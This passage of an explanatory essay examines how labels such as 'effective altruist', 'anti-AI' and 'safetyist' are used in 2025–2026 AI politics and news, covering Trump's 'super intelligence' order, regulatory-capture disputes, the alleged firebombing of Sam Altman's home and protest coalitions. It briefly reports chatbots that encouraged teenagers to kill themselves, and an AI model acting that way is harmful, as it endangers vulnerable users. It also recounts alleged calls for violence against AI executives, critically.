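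Nolan and Forlini quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wrote in February 2026, before the campaign, that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Objections to both uses belong to AI ethics, whose advocates have campaigned against them for years, but Hegseth linked them to effective altruism because they came from Anthropic.

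Critics on the left accuse effective altruists of being apologists for the AI industry, whereas the administration accuses them of holding it back. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argues in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gebru and Torres make a similar accusation with their acronym TESCREAL, which includes effective altruism. Some people in the movement have worked for AI laboratories and others have criticized them, so each side can find examples.

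The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, answered in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He says he first took the Defense Department's post for satire, and asks how a government that created a Department of Government Efficiency could be against effectiveness. In a 2026 newsletter post, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, he cites an estimate that donations to recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good reply to anyone who calls the movement sinister, but it doesn't address the objections of people who accept the charity work and oppose the movement's influence over AI policy.

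Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Many people in AI safety have also never belonged to the movement. Robinson concedes that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith.

It is also hard to establish who is an effective altruist. The movement has no leader or official spokesperson. According to Scribner, neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as one, although Time found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. An AFP report in Khaleej Times describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. The evidence supports saying that he has ties to effective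 altruism, but not that he is an effective altruist.

The meaning of "effective altruist" drifts easily, even in careful reporting. The summary of Gold's article describes effective altruists as people "who focus on reducing harm from the tech", which defines AI safety and leaves out the movement's charity work. Many people outside the movement also want to reduce harm from AI, since 71% of people in a Quinnipiac poll in the United States preferred stricter guardrails.

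The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Nolan and Forlini suggest that this fear has grown since the campaign started. A lot of alarming news about AI came out in the same weeks, so the campaign may have had little effect either way.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

In September Trump also tried to rename the technology, asking his followers to vote on a replacement for "artificial intelligence", which he considered inaccurate and "very ineloquent". Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* lists the options as "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. He then picked "super intelligence", which wasn't among them, and promoted it at the United Nations on 22 September.

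On 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Agencies do not have to change old regulations or contracts. For now, the new term covers exactly the same systems as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the technology's growing powers.

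On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The order contains no penalty, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that courts limit how far a president can press newspapers and companies. Scribner (2026) found in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* that the White House's site, AI.gov, still used the term. The staff soon added "SI.gov" in huge letters, but Salon confirmed that the address led to an error page. On 27 October Trump asked when the Wall Street Journal would start saying "SI", and promised to ban "AI" from "all relevant documents, and everything else".

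A White House spokeswoman said the name "super intelligence" should reflect "the full promise and opportunities of this technology", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Claims He Will Be 'Officially Banning'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) interprets the name as a positive gloss at a time of worry about security and anger over data centres. Some executives took it up quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos liked the change because "nobody wants an artificial sweetener". OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly use "AI", according to cash.ch's *Trump beharrt auf Begriff 'Superintelligenz'*. The Associated Press's style guide does too.

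The new name makes it easier to misunderstand people who want to halt only superintelligence. American law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. A spam filter meets that definition, so under the order it is "Super Intelligence". The Future of Life Institute's statement and Sanders and Casar's bill would prohibit superintelligence only in the older, narrower sense, but a reader who learned the word from the government could easily think both would ban all AI. There is no sign that Trump intended this confusion.

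### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. The changes looked similar but affected the institutes' work differently.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gave up a subject from AI ethics but kept the core of AI safety. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses such as fraud and child abuse images. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. The AI Security Institute continued to study loss of control,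 and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. CAISI still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and hostile influence, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

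The Trump administration and Marc Andreessen have both objected to the language of AI safety and AI ethics without drawing the distinctions that matter to researchers in the two fields. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for the US AI Safety Institute's research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as quoted by Prospect, condemned "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" in one list.

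### Is the industry frightening people into regulation?

Sacks made his best-known accusation in October 2025, in response to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of what AI might become. Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them. In the AI debate, people usually use the term to mean that a large company asks for rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. People who sincerely support such rules can help the company get them. The economist Bruce Yandle's example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists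 supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their sales. Andreessen has applied the comparison to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists.

Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in paperwork and testing.

- For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cost is 0.025% of revenue.
- For a start-up with revenue of $10 million, it is 50%.
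- If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, it is at most 1% for any company that has to pay.

Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that start-ups are among the company's most important customers. The exemption for smaller developers is a strong answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted the law to crush start-ups, although such a rule could still hinder a small company that was about to become large.

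Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, does not fit easily into Sacks's argument. He had warned about regulatory capture more than two years earlier, when he and Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023. He feared that politicians might appear to act but change little, except by adding rules that kept small companies out. Marcus still wanted strong regulation, and he had signed the pause letter. He is also one of the best-known sceptics of the industry's claims about its products, and has started AI companies himself. Someone can therefore think that AI companies exaggerate what they have built, that they will try to shape the rules in their favour, and that the rules should be strict.

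Evidence supports part of the charge. At the same hearing, Altman proposed a licence for the most capable models, which would have favoured a company that already had such a model. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the American government to restrict Chinese-made models and named DeepSeek, a competitor that gives its models away. Both times, OpenAI cited danger to argue for rules that would have burdened its rivals.

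But companies more often seem to want weaker rules. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to lighten its AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy and 10 influence over academics. The experts worried mostly about capture that leads to weak regulation, no regulation or the wrong priorities, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleged. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often each kind of capture occurs.

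Political spending shows the same pattern. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). It supports candidates it considers friendly to AI and campaigns against those who want regulation. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than 200 times what PauseAI had spent between 2023 and the middle of 2026. Supporters of regulation also have money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group that supports AI rules in February 2026. Brockman, who has paid to defeat candidates who want regulation, later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence, which would presumably require some regulation.

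The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator with a degree in computer science who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans from the largest developers. Early advertisements by an affiliated group attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. If most voters want stricter rules, there is little point in telling them that a candidate does too, so the label "anti-AI" probably works better with donors than with voters.

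### What Andrew Ng means by "anti-AI"

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers, Andrew Ng writes of an "anti-AI coalition" that spreads "propaganda". Ng taught machine learning to a very large online audience and joined Amazon's board in 2024. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He defines the coalition by its methods, and objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. A large British study found that talk of extinction mostly failed to do so, while messages about AI in warfare, environmental damage, job losses and harm to children worked better. Ng expects many such messages.

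Ng agrees that each of these subjects deserves serious attention, and asks whether a critic's position is consistent or changes with the polls. That is a fair test, but nearly all political campaigns test their messages, and someone who cares about both extinction and jobs isn't dishonest for choosing to talk about jobs. Ng also counts companies that exaggerate danger to block free competing models as part of the problem, so a company that builds AI could be spreading anti-AI propaganda. The label then describes arguments that Ng considers dishonest and that might slow AI down, rather than opposition to AI.

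Ng had made a narrower version of the claim in 2023, when he said large companies were promoting fear of extinction to avoid competing with free models. Hinton replied that his departure from Google didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies.

The investor Peter Thiel uses "opposing AI" even more broadly. In recordings of his lectures that reached Politico, he said Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up the issue to make themselves popular. Salon points out that Obama had called for public oversight of AI and that the pope's encyclical is about safeguarding people in an age of AI. Under almost any definition, both would count as trying to shape AI rather than oppose it.

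### How Transformer corrected "anti-AI"

Transformer changed the label "anti-AI" in its guide to protest groups after a commenter objected on PauseAI's behalf in November 2025. The commenter called PauseAI "an AI regulation and AI safety activist group", asked the editors to change the title, and thought most or all of the other groups would also reject "anti-AI". Transformer added its clarification on 28 November. The title now refers to groups "protesting over AI", and the opening sentence to activism that opposes "various aspects of AI".

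The correction was accurate for PauseAI, which would leave most existing systems alone, but less so for Stop AI, whose demands come close to a ban on all AI. The correction also improved the reporting, because a reader who knows that a group opposes "various aspects" will at least ask which ones.

PauseAI's supporters were also drawing a boundary. They wanted to be grouped with AI safety researchers, some of whom would rather keep their distance, and they left the label "anti-AI" to others who may not want it either. A resident who fights a data centre but uses a chatbot has as much reason as PauseAI to reject the label, but no organisation is likely to request a correction for her.

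Transformer's editors were describing groups that have a history with its funders. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter inspired PauseAI, funds Tarbell, which publishes Transformer and pays for journalists in other newsrooms. ControlAI frequently attacks Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. The editors disclosed both interests in the article. Nothing suggests that a funder asked for the change, and the readers' comments are enough to explain it. Still, funders can influence coverage by choosing which subjects they pay reporters to follow.

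Money from AI companies also reaches journalism. News Corp, which owns the New York Post and the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI for a reported $250 million or more over five years. OpenAI has also paid for Axios to open local newsrooms, and Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post. Safety funders are unlikely to match these sums.

### NPR's "safetyists" and "effective altruists"

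Journalists have been describing the factions since 2023. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) appeared days after the pause letter. A Washington Post guide, reprinted by ITPro Today as *Doomsday to Utopia*, warned that the groups were "fairly fluid" and that insiders disagreed on basic definitions. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) criticized "coded language" on all sides.

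The most detailed recent breakdown, NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), separates two groups that most people would put together. "Safetyists" are researchers and advocates who do AI safety work and call for regulation, while "effective altruists" generally provide the money. NPR says other factions often call effective altruists "AI Doomers". A year earlier, however, it had used the word for people who wanted to "hit the brakes", most of whom would be safetyists under its 2026 definitions.

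The table compares NPR's placing of five people with what they have said or done.

| Person | NPR's faction | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Safetyist | He does what NPR describes, but doesn't appear to use the word |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Effective altruist | Poorly: he campaigns and doesn't fund, and he co-founded MIRI's forerunner in 2000, before the movement existed |
| Holden Karnofsky | Effective altruist | Well: he co-founded the movement's largest funder, though he now works at Anthropic |
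| Dario Amodei | "Considered to be aligned" with effective altruism | Partly: he has ties to the movement but hasn't identified with it |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Effective altruist | Well: he publicly embraced the movement before his conviction for fraud |

NPR's clearest mistake is where it places Yudkowsky, who would be a safetyist by its own distinction. NPR also describes MIRI as focused on mathematical approaches to safety, although it now works mainly on policy and public warnings. The distinction itself is flawed because effective altruists do safety research as well as pay for it. Nolan and Forlini report that many have gone to work on safety at the leading companies, so a researcher can belong to both groups.

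"Safetyist" isn't neutral either. Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularised "safetyism" in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018) as a term for a culture that treats safety as sacred and won't trade it for anything else. Hinton and others worry about extinction, which isn't excessive caution if the danger is real. "AI safety researcher" or "AI safety advocate" would have identified the same people without the criticism.

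NPR was right to give AI ethics its own entry and to distinguish Steve Bannon's demand for a slower pace from Bernie Sanders's demand for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The distinction is more informative than calling both men anti-AI.

### What researchers have counted in the news

Studies of AI coverage mostly measure topics and sources. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

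At the second AIES, in 2019, Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues presented a study of 399 articles from five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Reporters covered AI's benefits more often than its risks, but were more specific about the risks. Both studies cover only the years before ChatGPT, and the balance has very likely changed since.

In a 2025 study, Mowafak Allaham and colleagues compared how news outlets in 27 countries covered the risks of AI. In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets prioritised different risks and used politicised language about them. That coverage came before officials began using "effective altruism" as an insult, so the gap between the outlets may be wider now.

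None of these studies shows how often reporters apply "doomer", "effective altruist" or "anti-AI" to people who reject the label, and nobody appears to have published such a count. Researchers could produce one by sampling articles and recording, for each use of a label, whether the reporter or a quoted source used it, whether it was in quotation marks, and whether the person described had a chance to reply.

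## What do violent acts do to the distinction?

Labels such as "doomer" and "anti-AI" do more harm when reporters apply them to someone accused of a crime. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a co-founder of Stop AI. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Commentators then argued over whether peaceful campaigners, or anyone who warns of extinction, shared the blame.

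### The threat of November 2025

The dispute inside Stop AI that autumn ended with Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, the group's new leader. Hall recalled Kirchner saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me", according to an Atlantic article excerpted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Members worried about what Kirchner might do and called the police, but nothing came of the call. He then missed a court hearing over the February blockade of OpenAI. On 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the police and the large AI companies' security staff.

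OpenAI locked its offices the same day. *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* (Wilkins) quotes a company message to staff about an activist who had "expressed interest in causing physical harm". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. But Stop AI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it feared he might be a danger to himself or others but knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the callers' claims.

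OpenAI's message described the activist as "from StopAI", but Techdirt notes that he had reportedly said he was "no longer part of Stop AI". He had co-founded the group and just lost his place in it, so "former member" is fairer.

### The attack of April 2026

Prosecutors say the man who attacked Altman's home on 10 April was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that he threw an incendiary device that set fire to a gate, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt. The affidavit also says he was carrying a document in which he advocated killing AI executives, gave names and addresses, and wrote of "our impending extinction".

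Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) calls the firearm a gun, which is misleading because American law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which carry between 19 years and life in prison. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

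None of these hearings settled whether Moreno-Gama is guilty. An affidavit only has to show probable cause, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, notes in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the law presumes him innocent. At the latest reported hearing, on 8 July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors would have to show enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis but that the defence was not seeking that option for now.

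Other claims about the attack need similar care. The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism *if* the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice, but the clue reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) is a young woman's call to Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is thin evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested two people (The Next Web, *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack*, 2026). They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and nobody has shown that AI was their motive.

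### Who condemned the attack and who cheered

The organisations that people blamed for the attack quickly condemned it. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

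Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. It also says he never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. After the attack PauseAI banned him, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised investigators might need the messages. This is PauseAI's own account, but investigators can presumably check it.

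He had a shorter encounter with Stop AI. He joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. According to KRDO, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

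People with no apparent tie to AI safety reacted very differently. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes Reddit and Instagram users joking about the attack and asking where to donate to the suspect's bail fund. Transformer's funding gives it some interest in contrasting responsible insiders with a public that welcomes violence, and a few comments can't show how common such views are. But the comments suggest a motive other than fear of extinction. Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, argued that the story appeals to people because it casts billionaire AI executives as powerful and almost unaccountable. People can resent Altman for that even if they have never heard of AI alignment.

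Property damage is also hard to assign to a camp. The Montreal vandals' slogan was about data centres, but they wrote it on a research institute. Crowds burned driverless Waymo taxis in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025, the latter during protests over immigration raids. Investigators say a group accused of plotting to attack a sports event at the White House also discussed attacking AI data centres in California (CBS News, *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event*). They don't allege that the group did more than discuss the data centres, and its other alleged targets included federal officials and satellite facilities, so the plot doesn't look much like a campaign against AI.

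### Do predictions of extinction invite violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes the charge more carefully. She accepts that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has never advocated violence. But according to Goldman, she argues that young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicalised when prominent people keep telling them that everyone is about to die. She thinks the lockdown in November was a warning that campaigners ignored.

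Someone who believes that a company will kill everyone could plausibly turn to violence by reasoning that killing one person is the lesser evil, much as in the trolley problem, where you can divert a runaway trolley so that it hits one person instead of five. The document that Villalobos describes also mentions extinction, so the suspect was apparently thinking about it.

But belief in the danger is a very poor predictor of violence. If the Politico poll is right, well over 100 million American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Two men are accused of acting on such a belief. Most people in that poll probably don't expect to die soon, and the risk of violence may be higher among the few who do, but nobody has measured it. If Ward is right about the psychosis, it is hard to know what Moreno-Gama would have done without the warnings, because a person in that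 state might have found another cause.

Campaigners answer that a sincere warning is not incitement, which is true under American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast that AI will cause extinction falls far short of that standard, though a list of executives' addresses with a call to kill them comes much closer. But Weiss-Blatt isn't accusing anyone of a crime, so the legal defense doesn't answer her point. Sincerity doesn't answer it either, because the suspect, according to Villalobos, wrote that he had to "lead by example" to show that he was sincere.

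Whether the warning is true matters more. If AI might kill everyone, keeping quiet to avoid provoking a few unstable people would be a terrible mistake, and nobody asks doctors or climate scientists to keep quiet for that reason. If the danger is imaginary, even a small added risk to Altman's family is too much. The dispute over responsibility therefore depends on how probable the danger is, which AI ethics and AI safety already disagree about. Whatever the probability, campaigners can be expected to state their uncertainty, direct anger at policies and companies, and avoid describing violence as reasonable, since they can do all of this without weakening their forecast.

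The other defence is that violence would defeat the cause. This is true of the plans campaigners have proposed. PauseAI wants a treaty with inspectors, and no attack on an executive would bring governments closer to signing one. OpenAI would appoint a successor and its rivals would keep developing AI, so the attack wouldn't prevent the harm campaigners fear, unlike pulling the lever in the trolley problem.

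But an argument from consequences won't dissuade someone who has concluded that peaceful methods have failed, as Kirchner allegedly had. PauseAI seems to have noticed this weakness. It later wrote that it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they wouldn't serve its goals.

PauseAI also argues that organised movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument after the attack. Neither case supports it, since Kirchner had helped start a protest group and Moreno-Gama had found two. The argument may still be true, because people who joined a march and calmed down don't appear in the news. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, similarly told Goldman that ignoring such groups' concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong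 to blame violence on the mere existence of the groups.

### Can a radical wing help the moderates?

Researchers call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a radical flank can draw attention to a subject and help everyone, or it can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if people turn violent. Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The blockades were unpopular but made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then gained ground.

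Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2022. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with it more easily. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

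If the result applies to AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little for PauseAI's image, but Stop AI's blockades might improve it.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and James Ozden later looked for the pattern outside the laboratory by surveying about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This correlation does not replicate the experiments, and because the disruption was peaceful, it is weak evidence about the effects of firebombs.

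Other experiments had the opposite result when people judged the group that committed the act or the movement as a whole. In a 2018 study of clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that violence by the anti-racists made people see them as less reasonable and support them less. In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking a motorway, reduced support for several movements.

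These findings fit together if the public can tell the wings apart. The moderates benefit from the comparison only when readers know that there are two groups to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an attack PauseAI gains 2 percentage points of support among people who can distinguish it from the attacker, and loses 6 among people who can't. If *t* is the share who can, PauseAI gains overall only when:

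2*t* − 6(1 − *t*) > 0, or *t* > 0.75

Three-quarters of the public would have to know the difference. It seems unrealistic to expect that when the groups have names as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI, the founders of one came from the other, and the suspect had posted on both groups' forums. Some commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". Goldman's article explains the groups' differences well, but its headline refers to them together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions". A researcher could test this by showing people reports of the same attack, only some of which distinguish the groups, and then asking whether they support PauseAI and whether they support a pause.

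### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

Organisations that fear such confusion have a strong reason to distance themselves from people who advocate violence before any occurs. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Sherman is a former television producer who hosts the podcast *For Humanity*. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down".

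The centre said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the wording and had meant that once the public learns that companies are risking their lives for AI, "the reasonable reaction is to shut it down". That may well be what he meant, but listeners couldn't be expected to understand that from his original words.

Sherman and the centre both fear extinction, so the boundary between them was one of language and tactics. The centre also had practical reasons to act. Altman had signed its statement, and it would struggle to get signatures from company executives while employing someone who talks about burning down their offices. But it lost someone who can talk to people who have never read a research paper, a skill many in AI safety lack.

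Stop AI's members reported Kirchner, one of the group's founders, to the police and warned the companies they were campaigning against, even though they admitted that they knew of no specific threat. This is better evidence of a commitment to non-violence than condemning an attack after it has happened.

But dismissing or expelling someone only determines who speaks for the organisation. Transformer reported that Sherman launched his own group in November 2025 to talk to the general public about the risk of extinction. Its audience may well take him for a spokesman for AI safety, and may never learn that the Center for AI Safety let him go.

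## Can these camps act together, and does the public tell them apart?

Groups this small can dismiss a spokesman who embarrasses them, but they can't avoid everyone they disagree with. In 2026, people who fear that AI could cause human extinction joined artists, religious leaders, bereaved parents and right-wing populists at two marches and in a Washington ballroom. Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put most of these groups' concerns into one bill.

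### The marches in London and San Francisco

PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly organised the London march on 28 February. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the marchers, "We do not agree on everything", but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

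Their reasons varied widely. A woman who makes picture books had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted the government to license legitimate uses of AI. A computing graduate doubted that present models could cause a catastrophe, but his main concern was being turned into a paperclip, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. Many people mentioned data centres and water. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI in her speech, which attacked the power of large companies.

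The organisers also wanted different things. PauseAI wants a pause, whereas Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, which could vote against one. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and later Pull the Plug, said campaigners didn't have to choose between present and future harms. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to lend weight to "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. He favoured alliances but felt the other group hadn't cooperated with him.

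Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, organised the "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco on 21 March. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests over AI safety. David Krueger and Nate Soares spoke about extinction, and several others spoke about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves.

Trazzi deliberately kept his demand narrow. He wanted each company to promise to pause if all the others did, and he was mainly addressing Anthropic's employees. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he told Understanding AI. He had made a similar demand of Google during his hunger strike. Four months later, when a journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause that every other company joined, Hassabis said, "I think so." Trazzi counts this as progress, but the promise doesn't require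 a company to do anything until its rivals make it too. He also didn't specify how a pause would work, which probably made it easier for 200 people to agree on one.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), nearly 300 people came to hear politicians, Hollywood actors, clergy, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

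Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, found that the speakers mostly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what these should be. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attacked the power of technology executives. Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and cut China off from American chips and knowledge. He also said "We're not doomers," which set him somewhat apart from many of the attendees.

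Sanders and Bannon disagree about China, which is serious because many politicians cite China as their reason for opposing a pause. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China get ahead. Sanders responds by proposing a treaty, while Bannon wants to weaken China first, which would make a treaty harder to negotiate.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The assembly may have encouraged her, but Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had also made the news that month.

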